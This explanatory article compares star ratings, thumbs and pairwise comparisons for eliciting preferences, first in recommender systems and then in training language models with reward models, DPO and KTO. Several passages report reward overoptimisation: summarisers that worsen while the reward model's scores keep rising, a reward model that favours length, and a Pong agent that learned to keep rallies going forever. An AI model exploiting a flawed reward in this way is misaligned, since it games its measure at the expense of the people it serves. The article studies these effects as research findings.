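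In 2017, Netflix replaced its stars with a thumbs up or down. A thumb is still an absolute rating, with two levels instead of five, though people sometimes cite the switch as a move away from ratings. The change does solve the problem in Shah's example, because a film that gets four stars on a bad day and five on a good one gets a thumbs up on both. But all the films a user likes now tie, including many that stars would have separated. Mood can also still change the answer for a film the user only barely likes or dislikes.

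A coarser scale may still be worthwhile if it gets more people to answer. *Rating: How Difficult is It?* (2011) assumes that users keep rating only as long as they think the benefits outweigh the effort. In the study, 348 people rated films and product reviews with a "like" button, thumbs, five stars and a 100-point slider. Earlier research had found that finer scales can please users and may make recommendations more accurate, but had largely ignored how much more work they take.

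Volunteers on Tournesol, a non-profit website, pick two YouTube videos and indicate which one the site should recommend more widely, and by how much. They are judging what other people ought to watch rather than their own taste. Fageot and colleagues give the example of videos about climate change. Most people would find it easy to rate a climate denial video as harmful and a climate scientist's talk as reliable. They would find it harder to decide which of two good explanations of climate change deserves more viewers, but the answer would be more useful.

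The effort of comparing videos may discourage people from taking part. Someone who hasn't seen either of two 20-minute videos needs to watch for 40 minutes before comparing them. Fageot and colleagues suggest that the extra effort may lead to more thoughtful judgments. The most committed volunteers may also end up making most of the comparisons, and their idea of a good video may not be typical.

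### Is it worth asking users anything?

A recommender can also learn from what people watch, without asking them to rate or compare. How useful a question is therefore depends on how much the answer adds to the data the recommender already has. Chen and colleagues tested this with a question on the MovieLens homepage from March 2023 to May 2024. Members saw a film title and, if they hadn't seen the film, guessed how they would rate it. Of the 26,020 guesses, 551 were usable for the test because the member rated the film at least a day later and had no earlier rating or viewing on record.

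Chen and colleagues compared these guesses with the predictions of MovieLens's recommender and of several recommenders they trained on up to 33 million ratings. The last column of the table shows how often each one correctly predicted which of two films a member would rate higher.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the later rating | Average error in stars | Pairs in the right order |
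|---|---|---|---|
| The member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| All recommenders and film data combined | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Recommender based on similar films | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Recommender based on hidden traits of films and members | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens's own recommender | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |
| The film's average rating | 0.25 | 0.86 | 62% |

The guesses also contained information that the recommenders lacked. Adding a member's guess to everything else cut the squared error by 26%, while adding everything else to the guess helped so little that the gain could have been due to chance. A member may know things that a record of ratings doesn't include, such as that the trailer was dull or that a friend with similar taste loved the film.

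Members were not clearly better than the trained recommenders at putting films in order. Members scored 72% and the trained recommenders 64 to 67%, but with only 77 members in this part of the test, the difference could be chance. MovieLens's recommender scored 56%, clearly worse than the members. If MovieLens had asked members which of two unseen films they expected to like more, the answers would have recorded only the order, which the trained recommenders predicted nearly as well. The answers would have left out how much members expected to like each film, where their guesses helped most.

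Members might have ordered the films better if they had compared them directly. Chen and colleagues inferred the order from separate guesses, some made months apart. But members got only 73% of pairs right even when they made the two guesses within a week of each other, so the delay doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy much.

The members' advantage also disappeared when the recommenders had plenty of data. In 238 cases, a member said they hadn't seen a film that they had rated at least a month earlier, typically about four years earlier. These were mostly old and popular films, and the members had rated a great many others. Their guesses correlated at 0.67 with their forgotten ratings, while the recommenders' predictions reached 0.69 to 0.73. In the main test, members might have done well simply by repeating their guess when they later rated the film. That can't explain the correlation here,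 because the ratings came before the guesses, so this result also shows that members' guesses are informative in themselves.

The 551 guesses are about 2% of the total, and they aren't typical. Members went on to rate 10.2% of the unseen films they had guessed at five stars, but 0.6% of those they had guessed at one. Giving more weight to the kinds of guess that rarely led to a rating didn't remove the members' lead. But MovieLens members are film enthusiasts, and those who answered chose to. Chen and colleagues also didn't test newer recommenders, such as those built on language models, which might close some of the gap.

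### Films people haven't seen and questions they don't answer

MovieLens displayed its question about 3 million times, and members ignored it 98.8% of the time. A service can't make up for the low response rate by asking each user a few questions and reusing the answers. Chen and colleagues tried replacing a member's guess about a film with summaries of that member's earlier guesses about other films, and the summaries added almost nothing. They suggest asking about the films the service is currently considering recommending.

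Comparing makes the shortage of answers worse, because a user needs to know both items. Among the members who did answer, 23% said they had seen the film. If seeing one film were independent of seeing another, they would have seen both films in only about 5% of pairs. The real share would be higher, because people tend to have seen the same popular films. A service can choose pairs from the films a user has already rated, but the answers then only refine its information about those films. Brun and colleagues allowed "does not know" as an answer to a comparison, and it might be the most common answer for an ordinary selection of films.

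Even when a user has seen every film, each comparison only shows how one film ranks against another. Brun and colleagues calculate that if a user's films already form five ranks, placing a new one can take three comparisons, whereas a rating takes one click. Choosing the comparisons well reduces how many are needed, but a user who ignores nearly every prompt may leave before the second one.

People can compare features of films they haven't seen. Kalloori and Ricci let users say, for example, that they prefer Italian films to Indian ones, and turned each answer into comparisons between particular films. This improved recommendations most for new users who had compared only a few films directly. Devavrat Shah suggested treating people's choices as comparisons instead of asking for them, so that a shopper who takes one of three products from a shelf counts as preferring it to the other two.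 This assumes that the shopper looked at all three.

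## How a recommender chooses which pair to ask about

A catalogue of 1,000 films contains 499,500 pairs, and a new user may answer only ten questions before leaving. Ten two-way answers can come out in 1,024 ways, just enough to single out one film in a thousand, but only if every answer rules out half of the remaining films. Answers about random pairs usually rule out far fewer. If almost everyone prefers the same film of the two, the answer is easy to predict and reveals hardly anything about this user.

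### One question, worked through

*Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes the loop that most methods for choosing questions follow. The recommender starts with a probability for each taste the user might have, usually based on earlier users. It asks a question, then raises the probability of the tastes that made the answer likely and lowers the others. It then either asks another question or stops and recommends something.

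Suppose that there are only two taste profiles, each with a probability of 50%. A user with profile 1 prefers film X to film Y with probability 0.9, and a user with profile 2 does so with probability 0.2. The chance that the user has profile 1 and picks X is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The chance that the user has profile 2 and picks X is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If the user picks X, the probability of profile 1 therefore rises to

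0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) ≈ 82%.

If the user picks Y, it falls to 11%.

The recommender can work out how much it expects to learn before it asks. The uncertainty of an answer is 1 bit if both options are equally likely and 0 if the answer is certain. The value of a question in bits is

uncertainty about the answer now − average uncertainty about it if the profile were known.

For X against Y, this is 0.993 − 0.595, or about 0.40 bits. The table compares X and Y with a second pair, V and W, on which the two profiles hardly differ.

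| | X against Y | V against W |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking the first film, profile 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance of picking the first film, profile 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Chance of picking the first film, overall | 55% | 55% |
| Probability of profile 1 if the user picks the first film | 82% | 45% |
| Probability of profile 1 if the user picks the second film | 11% | 56% |
| Information | 0.40 bits | 0.007 bits |

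The user's answers to the two questions are equally hard for the recommender to predict, but asking about X and Y is more than 50 times as useful as asking about V and W. The choice between X and Y is unpredictable because the user's taste is unknown, whereas the choice between V and W is unpredictable because users of either type are almost equally likely to pick either item. A simpler rule that picks the pair with the least predictable answer would rank the two questions equally.

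### More information or a better recommendation

Information about a user's taste is useful to a recommender only if it could change what the recommender suggests. Suppose it must recommend film P or film Q. P is worth 8 points to a user with profile 1 and 3 points to a user with profile 2, while Q is worth 4 and 6. If both profiles are equally likely, P averages 5.5 points and Q averages 5, so the recommender would suggest P.

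If the recommender first asks about X and Y, it will suggest P after the answer X and Q after the answer Y. Its suggestion will then be worth 6.5 points on average, 1 point more than without the question. This gain is called the expected value of information. Now add a film that is worth 9 points to both types of user. The question still supplies 0.40 bits of information, but its expected value is zero because the recommender will suggest the new film whatever the answer. Vendrov and colleagues object to choosing questions by information alone because often only a small part of the information affects the recommendation.

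The expected gain can also determine when to stop asking. *Active Collaborative Filtering* (Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin, 2003), which is about asking for extra ratings, proposes asking only when the expected benefit outweighs the delay and mental effort. But most methods consider only the next question, so they can stop too early. If the recommender can suggest only P or Q, asking about V and W has no expected gain, because it will suggest P after either answer. Yet if the user picks V and then answers a second, similar question the same way, the probability of profile 1 falls to 41%, which makes Q the better suggestion.

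Calculating the expected gain for every pair takes too long in a large catalogue. A million items make about half a trillion pairs, and for each pair the recommender has to find the best suggestion after either answer. In 2010, Viappiani and Boutilier proposed a shortcut in which the recommender starts with any pair, works out what it would suggest after each answer, and asks about those two items instead. In the example, it would replace X and Y with P and Q. If users never make mistakes, the answer reveals the profile for certain, and the gain rises from 1 point to 1.5. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that, under the same assumption, this replacement never makes a question worse.

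Vendrov and colleagues' software designs two imaginary items that would make the best question, then finds the closest real ones, which avoids searching the catalogue for the best pair. They also adapt the method to ask about a few features of each item, since comparing two complete descriptions can be tiring, especially by voice.

Simpler rules may sometimes be good enough. The method in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) re-ranks the options after every answer, then asks about the first pair in that ranking that the person hasn't compared yet, so it starts with the top option and those ranked just below it. Maystre and Grossglauser found that repeatedly sorting the items with a standard sorting algorithm works as well as the best methods for choosing pairs, with a tiny fraction of the computation. But they aim for a full ranking, and sorting 1,000 films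 once takes about 11,000 comparisons, far more than one user will make.

### Why near-ties can be the hardest questions

A recommender that looks for close contests may end up asking questions that the user can't answer. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) uses a simulated person who calls a tie with probability

e^−gap,

where the gap is the difference in value between the two options. This person calls a tie 37% of the time when the gap is 1, and always when it is 0. Real people who have to choose between two such options may pick one at random. According to *Active Preference Learning for Ordering Items In- and Out-of-Sample*, researchers commonly ignore the fact that some pairs produce noisier answers than others.

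A user may find it easy to choose between two films even when the recommender's predictions for them are nearly the same. Most of the films that MovieLens members rated were among the hundred that the recommender had ranked highest for them. Chen and colleagues found that within this group its predictions hardly separated the films a member would like from those they wouldn't. Many pairs were nearly tied in the predictions but not in the member's own preferences. These pairs are good candidates for a question because they are also made up of films the recommender is about to suggest.

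People may also find it hard to compare things that have little in common. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) model this in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*. Like Canal, Massimino and colleagues in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, they treat each item and the user's taste as points in space, and the user prefers the nearer item. They assume that people judge large distances less accurately than small ones. The table shows what this implies for a user whose taste lies one unit from the midpoint between two films, toward one of them. With these noise settings, the two models agree in the middle row.

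| Distance of each film from the midpoint | Picks the nearer film, usual model | Picks the nearer film, Nadagouda's model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 63% |
| 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 63% |

Under the usual model, people answer most clearly when the two items are very different, so software that relies on it tends to choose the most extreme pairs. Under the new model, the best pair is a moderate distance apart, and its items lie on opposite sides of the current best guess about the user's taste, in the direction where that guess is most uncertain. The distance is moderate because the model assumes that very different items confuse people, which is plausible but not established. Nadagouda and colleagues tested their method on synthetic preferences, text summaries and a simulated robot.

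### Learning the tastes from comparisons

Many real recommenders use matrix factorization, which describes each user and each film with a short list of numbers called features. To score a film for a user, the recommender multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. If a user's features are 2 and −1 and a film's are 0.9 and 0.2, the score is 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.6. If another film scores 0.5 for the same user, the gap is 1.1, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the user will prefer the first film 75% of the time.

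The recommender starts with rough values for the features and adjusts them until they make the observed comparisons as likely as possible. One user's answer changes the films' features, which changes the predictions for everyone else, so each user needs to compare only a few pairs. With 2,000 users, 3,000 films and three features each, the recommender has to learn 15,000 numbers instead of 6 million separate scores.

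This step-by-step adjustment could in theory get stuck on a poor solution, because small changes may stop helping before the features are right. Sankagiri, Etesami and Grossglauser (2025) proved in *Recommendations from Sparse Comparison Data* that this won't happen if the starting values are close enough to the true ones and there are enough comparisons. The squared error then shrinks by at least a fixed percentage with every step. The number of comparisons needed grows only slightly faster than the number of users and films combined.

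The guarantee is far from practical. For 2,000 users and 3,000 films, the theorem requires several trillion comparisons, but there are only about 9 billion ways to combine a user with a pair of films. The simulations needed only about 320,000 comparisons, or 160 per user, and they suggest that the starting values don't have to be close.

The theorem also assumes that each comparison reveals the exact probability of the user's choice. In the example above, the recommender would observe "75%", but a real user would only pick one film. Estimating that probability to within about four percentage points would take around 100 independent answers to the same question. Sankagiri and colleagues also used exact probabilities in their simulations, and leave ordinary yes-or-no answers for future work.

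Once a recommender has learned the films' features from other users, it only has to estimate each new user's features, so a few well-chosen questions can help. In *Two of a kind or the ratings game?*, Balakrishnan and Chopra (2012) start with features learned from ratings, ask the user to compare two items at a time, and choose each pair by how much information they expect the answer to give. They tested the method on Netflix ratings, on television viewing data and in a study with users.

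### Bayesian Personalized Ranking: comparisons nobody made

Many recommenders learn from pairs without asking anyone to compare items. *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2009) introduced the best-known method, Bayesian Personalized Ranking, which uses records such as clicks and purchases. If a customer bought one product and not another, the method treats the first as preferred. It infers no preference between two products that the customer bought, or between two that they didn't.

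Bayesian Personalized Ranking adjusts the features to make the inferred preferences likely, using the same logistic function as the Bradley–Terry model. It also penalises large feature values so that the model doesn't fit the records too closely. Using inferred preferences avoids a problem with training a recommender to predict 1 for every product a customer has bought and 0 for everything else. A model that learned this perfectly would predict 0 for every product the customer might buy next, so it couldn't put them in order.

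Rendle and colleagues tested Bayesian Personalized Ranking on 426,612 purchases by 10,000 customers of an online shop with 4,000 products. These purchases produce about 1.7 billion inferred comparisons, so the method learns from a random sample of them. They also used data from 10,000 Netflix customers, but removed the star ratings and tried to predict only which films a customer would rate. In both tests, they hid one item per customer and checked how often the recommender ranked it above items the customer had never chosen. Bayesian Personalized Ranking did better than the other methods, and on the Netflix data it did about as well with 8 features as another method did with 128.

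These results show that the method predicts what people will choose, not whether they will like it. In the Netflix test, a film a customer had given one star still counted as preferable to every film they hadn't rated. A customer may also have skipped a product because they never saw it, already owned it or couldn't afford it. Someone who answers a direct comparison has at least looked at both options.

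### Tests of question strategies

*Towards Conversational Recommender Systems* (Christakopoulou et al., 2016) studied restaurant recommendations for new users. Its system could ask absolute questions about one restaurant or relative questions about two. The paper compared several ways of choosing the next question, using synthetic and real data. Asking two questions improved recommendations by 25% over a system that didn't learn from answers. That figure measures the benefit of asking questions, not the advantage of relative questions over absolute ones.

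Boroomand and Wright (2025) tested the choice of pairs more directly in *Personalized Recommendations via Active Utility-based Pairwise Sampling*. Their method picks the question with the largest expected improvement in the recommendation. In one experiment, it had to find the ten best of 400 university applicants, with each applicant's estimated chance of admission serving as the correct answer. The 400 applicants form 79,800 pairs, and each method could ask about 100 of them. These are the averages over 100 runs:

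| How the method chose pairs | Share of its ten picks that were in the true top ten | Quality of the order (nDCG) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest expected improvement | 69% | 0.75 |
| Least predictable answer | 49% | 0.54 |
| At random | 21% | 0.21 |
| Fixed list covering different groups of applicants | 18% | 0.18 |

The second method probably lost because it wasted questions on mediocre applicants, whose order had no effect on the top ten. It can't have lost by asking about pairs on which the judge was undecided, because the simulated judge never made a mistake.

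In another experiment, Boroomand and Wright trained a recommender on MovieLens data from about 1,000 users, with five random comparisons per user, and then let it ask 10 to 50 more questions in total. It made better recommendations when it chose questions by expected improvement than when it asked random questions or none. But 50 answers added only 1% to the 5,000 comparisons it already had, and at least 95% of users answered none of the new questions. A noticeable improvement in the average recommendation from so few answers is surprising, and the result needs repeating on other data before anyone relies on it.

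They also compared learning from ratings with learning from comparisons, and found that comparisons recovered users' preferences much better from all but the smallest training sets. The design almost guaranteed this result, because they calculated a rating for each film and then drew each user's "true" order at random, giving films with higher ratings a better chance of a high place. Under their formula, a five-star film would rank above a three-star film only about five times in eight. The comparisons were taken from this order, but the ratings didn't reflect the random draws. The experiment therefore shows what happens if ratings are a poor guide to preferences, but it doesn't establish that they are.

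### What simulated users leave out

A simulated user has a fixed taste that determines every answer. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) explicitly assumes that each person has a single true measure of value and never answers wrongly. Each answer can then permanently rule out all the tastes that conflict with it. A real user who made a mistake on 10% of questions would have a 65% chance of making at least one in ten answers, and a single mistake could rule out the user's real taste.

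Methods that use probabilities can recover from mistaken answers, but they still need an accurate estimate of how common those mistakes are. In the example with X and Y, suppose the user isn't paying attention and clicks at random 30% of the time. The question then gives 0.18 bits of information on average instead of 0.40. After the answer X, the probability of profile 1 should be 73%, but a recommender that doesn't account for the random clicks will still put it at 82%. It will then use this overconfident estimate to choose its next question, and may stop asking too soon.

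Simulations usually also treat each answer as independent evidence. If the user picks X over Y twice, the probability of profile 1 rises to 82% after the first answer and 95% after the second. But someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it adds no new information, so the probability should stay at 82%. The same problem arises with different pairs if the user follows a habit, such as always picking the film on the left or the one with the more familiar title.

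Real users can also leave questions unanswered. Simulated users typically know every item and reply every time, whereas MovieLens members ignored nearly all the prompts they saw. A recommender should therefore consider how likely a user is to answer. A question that would improve the recommendation by 1 point but that only 5% of users could answer is worth 0.05 points on average, while one that would improve it by 0.2 points and that half of users could answer is worth 0.1. Viappiani and Boutilier's shortcut can pick questions that users are unable to answer, because it asks about films the recommender might suggest, which the user has usually not seen.

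In tests with real people, *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) used comparisons to find the answer or image that best suited each person, from 20 candidate answers to a question about food or 40 candidate images. Participants made 10 comparisons for food and 20 for images, without knowing which of three methods they were using. The paper's new method kept the advantage it had shown with simulated users. In one of the two conditions, however, participants played a character from a short description, which may have given them clearer and steadier preferences than their own.

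In the thesis *Pairwise Preferences Learning for Recommender Systems*, Qomariyah (2018) also chose informative pairs for real people, and tested a used-car recommender with 24 participants. Like the later study of car shoppers, the test evaluated pairwise comparisons against a standard product list rather than randomly chosen pairs, so it can't show how much the choice of pairs contributed.

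## Training AI models on human comparisons

AI companies use comparisons to change how a language model answers everyone, whereas a recommender uses them to learn what one person likes. The method comes from research on simulated robots and video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training software to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define, such as a good backflip. People watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds each. For each pair, they picked the better clip, called the two equal or said they couldn't compare them. With 900 such answers, collected in under an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

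Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons mainly because they had found that people could compare clips consistently much more easily than they could score them. They report this from experience and give no figures. They did measure how the format affects training, but they used a program instead of a human judge. The program had access to the true score of every clip and either reported it or picked the better of two clips. Training on comparisons worked much better than training on scores in the robot tasks, but neither format was consistently better in the Atari games.

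The program that gave the feedback never made a mistake, so comparisons can't have worked better on the robot tasks because they were more reliable. Christiano and colleagues think the true scores varied so widely in size that the learning software struggled to predict them. Human ratings on a five-point scale wouldn't cause that problem.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts and collected about 65,000 comparisons. They justify choosing comparisons over scores in a footnote that cites a 2019 paper on evaluating chatbots. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Its annotators scored each answer from 1 to 7 and then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, but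 the reward model learned only from the rankings. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank several answers at a time to collect comparisons faster. This explains why they chose rankings over single pairs, but not why they chose rankings over scores. Ouyang and colleagues also doubted that comparisons were the most efficient kind of feedback, and suggested that annotators could edit or criticise answers instead.

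So the belief that people compare more reliably than they rate entered AI training largely on one team's experience and a citation.

### Fitting the reward model

A company first has a language model write two or more answers to each prompt, and annotators choose between them. It then trains a reward model, usually a copy of a language model altered to produce a single number instead of the next word. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which for one pair is

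loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^−gap)),

where the gap is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. The expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry chance that the preferred answer wins, so lowering the loss means making the annotators' actual choices more probable.

Suppose the reward model scores one answer 2.0 and the other 0.9. If the annotator preferred the first, the gap is 1.1, the predicted chance of that choice is 75%, and the loss is 0.29. If the annotator preferred the second, the gap is −1.1, the predicted chance is 25%, and the loss is 1.39.

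| Gap | Predicted chance of the annotator's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 0.29 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1.1 | 25% | 1.39 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 5.01 |

After each pair, training adjusts the two scores to lower the loss. The size of the adjustment is proportional to how far the predicted chance fell short of 100%, so the wrongly ordered pair above has three times the effect of the correctly ordered one (0.75 against 0.25).

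As the last row of the table shows, a reward model that scores an easy pair correctly gets a very large loss when an annotator clicks the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however large the difference in reward. This keeps the predicted probability of either choice at or above 5%, so the loss for one pair can't exceed 3.0.

Comparisons don't set a zero point for the scores, so after training, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores so that answers written by their annotators averaged zero. A positive score then means that an answer scored above the annotators' average across prompts, though it may still score below an annotator's answer to the same prompt.

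### Training the language model to score well

In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm doesn't maximise the score alone. It maximises

score − β × log(new probability of the answer / original probability),

where the original probability comes from the language model as it was before this step. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that model, and β sets its strength.

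The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those that people compared. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers with progressively weaker penalties. People liked the summaries better at first, then less, although the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The reward model also favoured longer summaries. When annotators had improved a summary with an edit that shortened it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

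It helps to keep collecting comparisons during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, the software sometimes learned to play Pong without losing or scoring points, so the rallies went on forever. Comparisons of clips from later in training would have shown that people prefer a player who scores.

The same problem can arise without comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in quality when they optimised summaries for ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. A reward model trained on ratings would presumably fail in the same way.

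### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on the same pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, usually called DPO, rests on a known result about the penalised objective above. Write p₀(y) for the original probability of an answer y, p(y) for its probability under the best possible new model, and r(y) for its reward. Then

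p(y) = p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers to the prompt add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

r(y) = β × log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β × log Z.

Nobody can calculate Z in practice, because that would mean summing over every answer the model could write. But the loss needs only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, which have the same Z, so it cancels. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l,

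gap = β × [log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))].

Putting this gap into the earlier loss leaves only probabilities that the language model already calculates, so it can learn directly from the pairs, in effect serving as its own reward model.

Before training, the new and original models are identical, so the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the gap grows to 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or about 0.14, and the loss falls only to 0.63. With the same β, the odds between the two answers would have to shift by a factor of e^11, about 60,000, for the model to predict the annotator's choice with 75% confidence. Small changes to each word can add up to this shift, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words. Making each word of a 200-word preferred answer 5.7%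 more likely would be enough, if the probability of the rejected answer stayed the same.

In this derivation, comparisons have an advantage that is unrelated to how reliably people answer. A rating of a single answer would leave Z in the formula, but a comparison depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so Z cancels. The zero point of the scores stays unknown for the same reason.

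Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. In later tests by Wang and colleagues on a 70-billion-parameter model, no version of DPO beat reinforcement learning. On a length-adjusted test judged by GPT-4 Turbo, the best DPO version scored 41.1, while the two reinforcement learning algorithms scored 43.8 and 57.6. This wasn't quite a fair test, because the reward model used for reinforcement learning was trained on ratings as well as comparisons, while DPO used only the comparisons.

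### What each format assumes about the annotator

The basic loss assumes that an annotator picks one of two answers and makes fewer mistakes when the difference in quality is larger. Feedback collected in other formats requires different assumptions.

A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all rankings together, the reward model began to memorise its training data within a single pass, because each answer appeared in up to eight pairs and the pairs from one ranking were closely related. They fixed this by averaging the loss over all the pairs in a ranking and treating the result as one example. The loss still counts each pair as a separate judgment, but an annotator who loses track of one answer among nine and puts it last instead of first gets eight pairs wrong at once. The Plackett–Luce model instead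 treats the ranking as a series of choices, and Rafailov and colleagues show that it also works with DPO.

Annotators can also say how much better one answer is. Wang and colleagues had preferences of strength 1 ("slightly better"), 2 ("better") and 3 ("much better"), and tried two ways to use them. The first, taken from earlier work, subtracts the strength from the gap between the two answers' scores before calculating the loss. If the gap is 1.1 and the annotator said "much better", the loss rises from 0.29 to 2.04, and it stays substantial until the gap is well above 3. This method assumes that "much better" means the same difference in score for every annotator and prompt. The second multiplies the loss by the strength, which gives 0.86 in this example, as if the reward model had been shown the pair three times. It assumes only that strong preferences should count for more. This weaker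 assumption seems safer, because the people who judged web pages for Carterette and colleagues often disagreed about which preferences were definite. *ResponseRank* avoids fixed distances by ranking comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest.

Projects treat ties differently. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two scores together. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged annotators to call ties and then left the tied pairs out of training. Meta used only pairs with a clear winner when it trained Llama 3 with DPO. Leaving out ties discards the annotator's judgment that the gap between the two options is small.

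Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested two models from the 1960s and 1970s that give ties their own probability. In the Rao–Kupper model, a judge calls a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold. The Davidson model keeps Luce's rule about odds, so ties don't change the ratio of wins to losses. The table shows both models for a gap of 1.1, with the threshold set so that two equally good answers tie half the time.

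| Model | Better answer wins | Tie | Worse answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 75.0% | – | 25.0% |
| Rao–Kupper | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| Davidson | 40.2% | 46.4% | 13.4% |

When the judge names a winner, the Davidson model, like Bradley–Terry, has the judge pick the better answer three times as often as the worse one. In the Rao–Kupper model, the ratio is five to one, because its threshold turns most mistakes into ties. Mistakes usually happen when the perceived difference is small.

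Chen and colleagues found that adding nearly equal pairs to ordinary DPO training made translations and summaries worse. Adding the same pairs to versions of DPO built on the two tie models did not, and the resulting models stayed closer to the original model. But no person had judged these pairs to be ties. For translation, the researchers paired the two of 32 candidates with the closest automatic quality scores, and for summaries, they used a model already trained with DPO to pick the pairs. Real annotators may use the tie button to skip a hard pair, which neither tie model allows for.

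At the other extreme is a thumbs up or down on a single answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train language models on such labels. (The letters stand for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose theory of gains and losses inspired it.) *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the formulas. Like DPO, KTO starts from the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become, and then compares it with a reference point, z₀:

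- for a thumbs up, loss = λ × [1 − s(β × (log ratio − z₀))]
- for a thumbs down, loss = λ × [1 − s(β × (z₀ − log ratio))]

Here s is the logistic function and λ is a weight, which can differ between the two labels if, for example, bad answers matter more or are rarer. Training moves liked answers above the reference point and disliked ones below it. The reference point takes the place of the second answer in a pair, much like the imaginary item in the SCoRa model of Fageot and colleagues. With a weight of 1, the loss on one example can't exceed 1, so a single misclick has a limited effect.

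In its creators' experiments, KTO matched or beat comparison-based methods. A company can use it to train a model on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in a chat window, where there is usually no second answer to compare. But like SCoRa, it assumes a single threshold, even though strict and lenient users will have different ones.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

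In most studies that train models on both ratings and comparisons, the two sets of data differ in more than format. Kreutzer and colleagues, who got better reward models for translation from ratings, had one group of students rate and another compare. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia designed HelpSteer2-Preference to remove such differences. It has both ratings and comparisons of the same answers to the same prompts, and every reward model started from the same language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The models trained on ratings learned to predict each answer's score, with squared error as the loss.

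The test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks, each with one answer known to be better. A reward model passes a task if it scores that answer higher.

| What the reward model learned from | Tasks passed (average of four categories) |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Ratings of five qualities, including helpfulness | 92.4% |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, strength subtracted from the gap | 91.5% |
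| Comparisons, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons, winner only | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons, loss multiplied by strength | 93.7% |

With this many tasks, luck could easily move a result by half a point, so the best model trained on ratings (93.0%) and the best one trained on comparisons (92.7%) are effectively tied. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format hardly matters as long as training uses everything the annotators said. Training only on which answer won, which is all that most projects record, gave the lowest score. Adding such choices to a model that had already learned from ratings didn't help, while adding graded choices raised its score to 93.7%. Some of that gain may come from having more judgments of each answer. The team then reached 94.1% by exaggerating the change that the comparisons had made to the model.

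However, the annotators saw both answers while rating them, and only then said which was better. Their ratings were therefore partly comparisons already, and the preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences between the ratings. The experiment shows that ratings of individual answers can train a reward model as well as graded preferences can, but it can't show that people who see one answer at a time would give equally useful ratings.

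Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, come closer to testing that, though they didn't train a model. They had 33 computer science students rate answers individually and, at a different time, compare the same answers in pairs. Agreement between students was about the same in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. But choices inferred from the students' own ratings matched their direct choices only 60% of the time, counting ties as a separate answer. Most pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format didn't do so in the other. The two formats may therefore be equally reliable but measure somewhat different things, so a project can't assume from similar agreement that one can replace the other.

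Annotation quality matters far more than format. Wang and colleagues point to results on the hardest chat questions in RewardBench, where guessing would score 50%. Reward models trained on three older datasets, which included both comparisons and ratings, stayed below 60%. A similar model trained on the HelpSteer2 ratings passed 80%. On the same questions, the best models trained only on ratings or only on comparisons from HelpSteer2-Preference differed by at most two points.

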